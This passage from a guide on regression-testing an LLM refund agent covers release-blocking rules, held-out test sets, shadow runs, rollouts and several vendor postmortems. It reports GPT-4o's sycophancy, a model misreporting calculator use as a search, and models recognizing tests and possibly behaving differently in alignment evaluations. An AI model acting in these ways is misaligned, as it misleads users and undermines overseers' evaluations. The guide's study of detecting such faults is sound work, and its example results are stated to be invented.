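An "unlucky draw" is one at the 95th percentile. The last row has the same value twice because the method always selects the same cases from the same history.

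Most of the improvement in the median came from grouping by past results, which doesn't require analyzing traces. Analyzing traces mainly reduces the risk of an unlucky choice of subset. Its advantage was smaller when the surrounding code also changed, and in that setting it mostly disappeared once the subset reached 20% of the suite. The 10% subset used about a tenth of the tokens, so the savings didn't come from choosing easy tasks.

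A four-point error is acceptable for tracking a total but too large for catching a five-point regression. Running both versions on the same subset might cancel some of the error, but the study didn't measure this. The method also tends to select typical cases, so it may miss unusual failures, as Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge. One of their variants reserves 10% of its choices for the least typical cases.

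For the refund agent, a 10% subset would have 30 cases. It might include four requests above $200, or none, because the method balances the subset by past results, not by policy rules. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* acknowledges that it tested how well its own shortcuts estimate scores, but not how often they would miss a regression or change a release decision.

Finding failures early can require different test cases than estimating the total number of failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) adapted seven selection techniques to agents and found that choosing tasks that a model judge rated as difficult exposed failures sooner.

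Muse et al. and Ayyad et al. tested their methods only on agents that repair software. A refund agent doesn't edit files or run tests, so CASPER would need new measurements, such as the number of order lookups. Until someone tests these methods on customer service, a simpler plan is safer. After each edit, the refund team could run every case designed to provoke a severe violation, plus a few from each slice. Running 60 cases ten times each costs about $32 with caching. If the results are good, the team can keep the edit for now, but it should still run the full suite before every release. Ayyad et al. suggest a similar schedule, with a full run every week and subsets in between.

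### A rule for blocking a release

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends deciding in advance which results block a release and which require further review, because even good tests may otherwise fail to influence what a team does. The refund team could use this rule:

1. **Severe violations:** one confirmed case blocks the release. The list contains only refunds without a successful identity check and disclosures of another customer's data.
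2. **Everything else:** no slice's pass rate may fall by more than five points.
3. **Inconclusive results:** a named person reviews the runs before the release can go ahead.

For the second part, the team calculates a 90% interval for the change in each slice:

(p_c − p_b) ± 1.645 · √[p_b(1 − p_b)/n + p_c(1 − p_c)/n]

Here p_b and p_c are the pass rates of the baseline and the candidate, and n is the number of times each was run. The slice passes if the whole interval is above −5 points and blocks the release if the whole interval is below −5. If the interval includes −5, the result is inconclusive.

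The list of severe violations has to be short because zero tolerance gets stricter as the number of runs grows. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing a test with 300 runs and a 95% chance with 3,000. That strictness is reasonable for leaked customer data but not for an overlong reply.

Although breaking the $200 limit costs money, the limit isn't on the list because the baseline already breaks it in 3% of runs. Zero tolerance would block every candidate that did no better, including an exact copy of the baseline. A limit inside the `issue_refund` tool would protect the shop better than any release rule. If the baseline commits one of the listed violations, blocking the candidate doesn't protect customers, because the live agent has the same fault and the team has to fix or restrict it.

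### Applying the rule to change A

Before testing, the team writes down what change A should alter. The agent may now refund a broken lamp without asking whether the customer would prefer a replacement, so the team updates the tests that expected that question. It then runs all 300 cases ten times on each version. These results are invented:

| Slice | Runs per version | Baseline | Candidate | Change in points (90% interval) | Verdict |
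|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 300 | 100% | 100% | No violations | Pass |
| Eligible refunds up to $200 | 1,100 | 86% | 95% | +9 (+7.0 to +11.0) | Pass |
| Requests after 30 days | 400 | 94% | 93% | −1 (−3.9 to +1.9) | Pass |
| Requests above $200 | 400 | 97% | 85% | −12 (−15.3 to −8.7) | Block |
| Missing or wrong order number | 400 | 84% | 81% | −3 (−7.4 to +1.4) | Review |
| Other questions | 400 | 95% | 96% | +1 (−1.4 to +3.4) | Pass |
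| All runs | 3,000 | 90.9% | 92.2% | +1.3 | Not used |

Failures on requests above $200 rose from 12 to 60, but the total still rose because eligible small refunds make up more than a third of the suite, and change A helped with those. A team that looked only at the total would release the candidate. Averaging the five ordinary slices equally would have shown a fall from 91.2% to 90.0% on the same runs.

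The rule blocks the release. The team might add "refunds above $200 always go to a human, even if this delays the answer" to the prompt and try again. Because this changes the prompt again, the next release test has to cover every slice, not just the one that failed.

A person should review the runs in the slice with missing or wrong order numbers. If the slice's true drop is three points, the team would need about 1,950 runs of each version to show that the drop is less than five points, so reading the runs is quicker. Suppose the reviewer finds that the candidate no longer asks which order the customer means and picks the latest one. That is fine if the customer has one order but a mistake if they have two. The reviewer should then mark the guess as a fault, and the team should add more cases with two orders.

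### How tuning wears out a suite

Each time the team edits the prompt, reruns the suite and keeps the better version, the score becomes a little less trustworthy, partly because that version may have scored higher by luck. Suppose the team tries 20 wordings, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and runs each one 200 times. The observed rates will vary by about two points either way, and the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average, even though its true pass rate is still 90%.

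The prompt also becomes fitted to the particular test cases. If a test about a cracked vase keeps failing, somebody may add a sentence to the prompt about fragile items, which fixes that test but confuses the agent about lamps. Rehan's hidden tests exposed the same weakness in TDAD's revised prompts.

The usual remedy is to hold some cases back. The refund team could tune its prompt on 200 cases and keep the other 100 for release decisions, with a few precautions:

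- Keep all versions of one request on the same side of the split. A reworded copy of a visible case is barely hidden.
- Include every slice in the hidden set, with enough runs to apply the release rule.
- Run the hidden set only on a candidate that the team is ready to release, and record each use.
- Once somebody has read a hidden failure and edited the prompt to fix it, move that case to the visible set and write a new hidden one.

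The last precaution matters most, because a hidden set that blocks three candidates in a row has also guided three rounds of edits.

Comparing pass rates on the visible and hidden test cases shows how far the agent has been overfitted to the visible ones. Suppose the baseline passes 90% of the visible runs and 89% of the hidden ones, while the candidate passes 96% and 90%. The gap has grown from one point to six, so most of the apparent improvement probably applies only to the visible cases. The candidate's gap alone would not show this, because the hidden cases may be harder.

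With repeated use, a small subset of tests becomes less useful sooner than the full suite does. Ayyad and colleagues' method selects the same cases until new full runs replace the old history, so every edit in between is tested on the same 10% of cases. Refreshing the subset after each full run helps, as does drawing some of its cases at random each time.

Suites also go out of date as the agent and its customers change. Zhou recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases for comparing versions and turning newly discovered failures into additional tests. The team will have had more time to tune the agent against the frozen cases than against the new ones, so it is better to report the two sets of results separately.

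There is little evidence yet on how best to grow a test suite. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants revised a prompt using either a tool for growing the test set alongside it or a baseline tool. On 20 held-out questions, an average of 4.25 answers differed between the original and final prompts for people who grew their test sets, and 3.25 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison did not measure whether the new answers were better.

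## Regressions found after release and what the tests had missed

A candidate can pass every test, including the hidden ones, and still turn out worse once customers use it. This has happened to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published accounts describe which tests had passed and how long each fault lasted.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

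OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

The update did well in offline tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, since both used approval as a measure of quality. A refund team that relied on satisfaction ratings would make a similar mistake with change A, because a customer who gets $260 without waiting for a human will probably be delighted.

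By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old model that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was live for about five days. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over behavioral problems even when the metrics looked good.

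### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 came from the systems that serve its models, so a customer's pinned model name stayed the same throughout. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes them:

- From August 5, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine load-balancing change on August 29, after which the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
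- From August 25, misconfigured servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- In late August, a code change exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users reported problems, but their reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the bugs.

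The character bug lasted until September 2. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the routing bug as ending on September 4 and the compiler bug on September 5, except in Opus 3, where it lasted until September 12. Anthropic then wrote more sensitive tests, decided to run them continuously on its production systems, and added a check for unexpected characters.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests. The objection is fair for the compiler bug, since a unit test could have compared the fast, approximate method of choosing tokens with the exact one. However, whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, so a small test might have missed it too.

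A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. A sentence in a prompt can hide a fault in the same way, so a team should test deleting a seemingly redundant rule as it would test any other edit.

### A length limit that passed weeks of testing

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of which closely resembles change A. The new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100.

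Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the prompt edit with the model on April 16. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests on copies of the prompt with individual lines removed. One test showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points, and the two prompts give different results on 12% of cases, a paired test needs about 1,140 cases for 90% power. With 300 cases, it would miss the drop more than half the time. A property check for brevity would have recorded the edit as an improvement.

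The second change, which took effect on March 26, introduced a bug in the surrounding code. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10.

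In the third change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. More testing would hardly have helped, since Anthropic already knew from its tests that results would be slightly worse.

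Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines to test what each one does. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code.

### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. No test had flagged the change, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to count how often it appeared.

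The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4, when OpenAI broke responses down by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, one reward had favored metaphors with creatures, and the pattern had spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the same pattern. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent's prompt.

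Mentioning a goblin in a reply does little harm. But if the refund agent started writing long apologies after change B, the habit would spread in much the same way, because no single reply would look like a fault.

### Tests that might have caught these faults

The matches in this table are inferences from how each fault behaved. They aren't results from the companies' accounts.

| Fault | Test that might have caught it |
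|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A metamorphic relation: the model's opinion of a plan shouldn't depend on whether the user likes the plan |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | A fixed set of cases, repeated on the live service from many accounts |
| Stray characters | A property check on the characters in every reply |
| Dropped tokens | A comparison of the approximate and exact methods on the same inputs |
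| Length limit | A paired comparison on more than 1,000 varied coding tasks |
| Deleted reasoning | A metamorphic relation: an hour's pause shouldn't change what the agent does next |
| Goblins | Behavioral diffing, with separate results for each personality |

The routing fault would still have been hard to catch in its first weeks. It affected 0.8% of requests, so 100 independent test requests would have had only a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and one odd answer in 100 looks like ordinary variation. A monitor on the model's endpoint would have had the same problem.

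The relation about pauses is worth adding to the refund suite, because customers often answer the agent's question hours later.

### Shadow runs

Before any customer sees the candidate's answers, the team can try it on real requests in a shadow run:

1. A customer writes, and the baseline replies as usual.
2. A program gives the candidate the same conversation up to the customer's message.
3. The candidate's tools work on a copy of the shop's data from that moment. It can call `issue_refund` or `escalate`, but no money moves and no colleague gets a case.
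4. The program runs the property checks on both traces and compares the two decisions.

The copy has to reflect the state before the baseline replied, or the candidate may find that the order already has a refund. If `verify_identity` texts a code to the customer, the team also needs a harmless stand-in for that tool.

Stored conversations can also help predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from several GPT-5 releases. They cut each conversation after a user's message, had the next model write the reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, compared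 with 7 using OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used replay to estimate how often behaviors would occur after release, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. But replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most, which are the ones that matter for finding regressions. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

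Testing cannot reliably detect very rare faults. OpenAI says its experiments cannot detect behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. The refund agent has 2,000 conversations a day, so a month of shadow runs without a violation shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 20,000 conversations.

A shadow run also tests only one reply at a time. If the candidate asks which order the customer means, the customer's next real message will be a response to the baseline's reply, not to that question. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no clear benefit from simulating more turns, but they were studying chat. The refund agent verifies a customer on one turn and pays on another, so the team should let a simulated customer continue some of the conversations.

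For agents with more complicated tools, a second language model can simulate the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw one real and one simulated run and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after they gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. Simulated results could keep a replay going when the candidate takes a path that isn't in the recording.

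### Releasing to a few customers first

Next, the team gives the candidate to perhaps 5% of customers. It should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation. The baseline serves everyone else over the same days, so a holiday rush would affect both versions.

This stage is slow to detect regressions in small slices. Five percent of 2,000 daily conversations is 100, and only about five of those concern refunds above $200. If the candidate's pass rate on these requests has fallen from 97% to 85%, the team needs about 77 of them, or roughly 15 days of traffic, to detect the drop with 90% power. Property checks on every live trace can detect the first unauthorized refund within minutes.

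The team should set the length of the trial and its stopping rules beforehand, using the same thresholds as for any release. OpenAI rolled out its GPT-4o update to all users within about a day, and the problem became clear two days later. A slower rollout would probably have exposed far fewer people. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it goes further.

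### How long a rare violation stays hidden

Some faults need a human reader. Suppose the agent makes a promise that the policy doesn't allow in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and staff read a random 5% of the 2,000 conversations each day. The number of violations they can expect to see is:

2,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.1 per day

Reviewers will therefore see a violation about once every ten days on average, and by then about 20 customers will have received a false promise. There is a 37% chance that the reviewers see none in the first ten days, and a 5% chance that they see none in the first 30. If they overlook one violation in five, the average rises to 12.5 days.

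Choosing which conversations to review helps more than reviewing them faster. If these promises occur only in requests above $200, which make up 100 conversations a day, the same 100 reviews would find both of the day's violations. Some reviews should still be random, because nobody knows where the next fault will be.

Reviewers can also look for conversations in which the user became annoyed. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using models to search past conversations for users whose mood got worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. If the refund agent's faults followed the same pattern, reading such conversations would cut the average wait to about five days. But this would miss cases where a customer was happy to receive a refund that the rules didn't allow.

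### Rolling back the prompt and the model together

When a release goes wrong, the team should restore the baseline's whole manifest. If it went back to Opus 4.5 but kept a prompt tuned for Opus 5.5, customers would get an untested combination. Claude Code had a similar problem when a one-sentence length limit that Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7 also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and made them worse. Anthropic has now told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they're meant for.

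A quick prompt edit can limit the damage during a rollback, as it did for GPT-4o. But the edit is untested, so the team should remove it once the old version is back.

Rolling back the agent doesn't recover money it has already paid out. The team needs the stored traces to find the affected customers, and it must decide what to do with open conversations. If there are only a few, handing them to a human is simplest.

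Undoing change B also requires the old model, so the refund team can't do it once Opus 4.5 retires on January 22. A 15-day trial would have to start by early January, and December would be safer.

### When the requests change and the agent doesn't

In January, many people write about gifts and don't have an order number. Suppose the agent handles 84% of these requests correctly and 95% of all others. If the share of gift requests without an order number rises from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate on live traffic falls from 93.9% to 90.6%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

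To separate the two explanations, the team reruns a fixed set of cases, with the same test orders and the same simulated customer, and compares the result with earlier runs:

| Live pass rate | Fixed cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Customers are asking for different things |
| Falls | Fall | The model, prompt, tools or data changed |
| Steady | Fall | The agent changed in a way that current requests rarely expose |

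A result in the first row can still indicate a problem. The fixed set may contain no cases involving gifts, in which case the agent has a weakness that the suite never covered. This isn't a regression, but the team should fix it and add new cases.

Williams and colleagues used the same idea to explain their errors. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's time in service and from its own, so that only the conversations differed. That difference alone would have put their estimates off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from mismatches between the replay system and the real one. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also editing its system prompts during those periods.

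### Models that recognize a test

A fixed set of cases has one further weakness, which is that the model may be able to tell that it's a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for signs of this in its own real conversations, in replayed ones and in six groups of standard tests:

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the run as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
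| Its reasoning refers to the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Its reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The giveaways were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file named `solution.py`. Some real users also set off the detector by trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

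Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. It may solve a programming exercise the same way whether or not it identifies the exercise as a benchmark. The evidence that behavior changes is stronger for alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives or cheats. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some of these tests. In the alignment tests that Williams and colleagues examined, reasoning about being tested also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often than it did in replayed conversations.

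None of these studies tested a refund agent, but change B could carry the same risk. If the new model recognizes the refund suite and the old one didn't, it might follow the $200 rule more carefully in tests than with customers, and the suite would show an improvement. The generator's cases would be easy to recognize because they use refunds of exactly $200.01 and the fake social security number 999-00-1234.

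The team can mix test cases with real conversations, ask the candidate to identify the tests, and rewrite those it recognizes. The team can also compare the candidate's decisions on the suite with its decisions on similar replayed conversations. If the candidate escalates 99% of large refunds in the suite but 90% in replay, the replay figure is probably the better estimate of how often it will escalate them for real customers.
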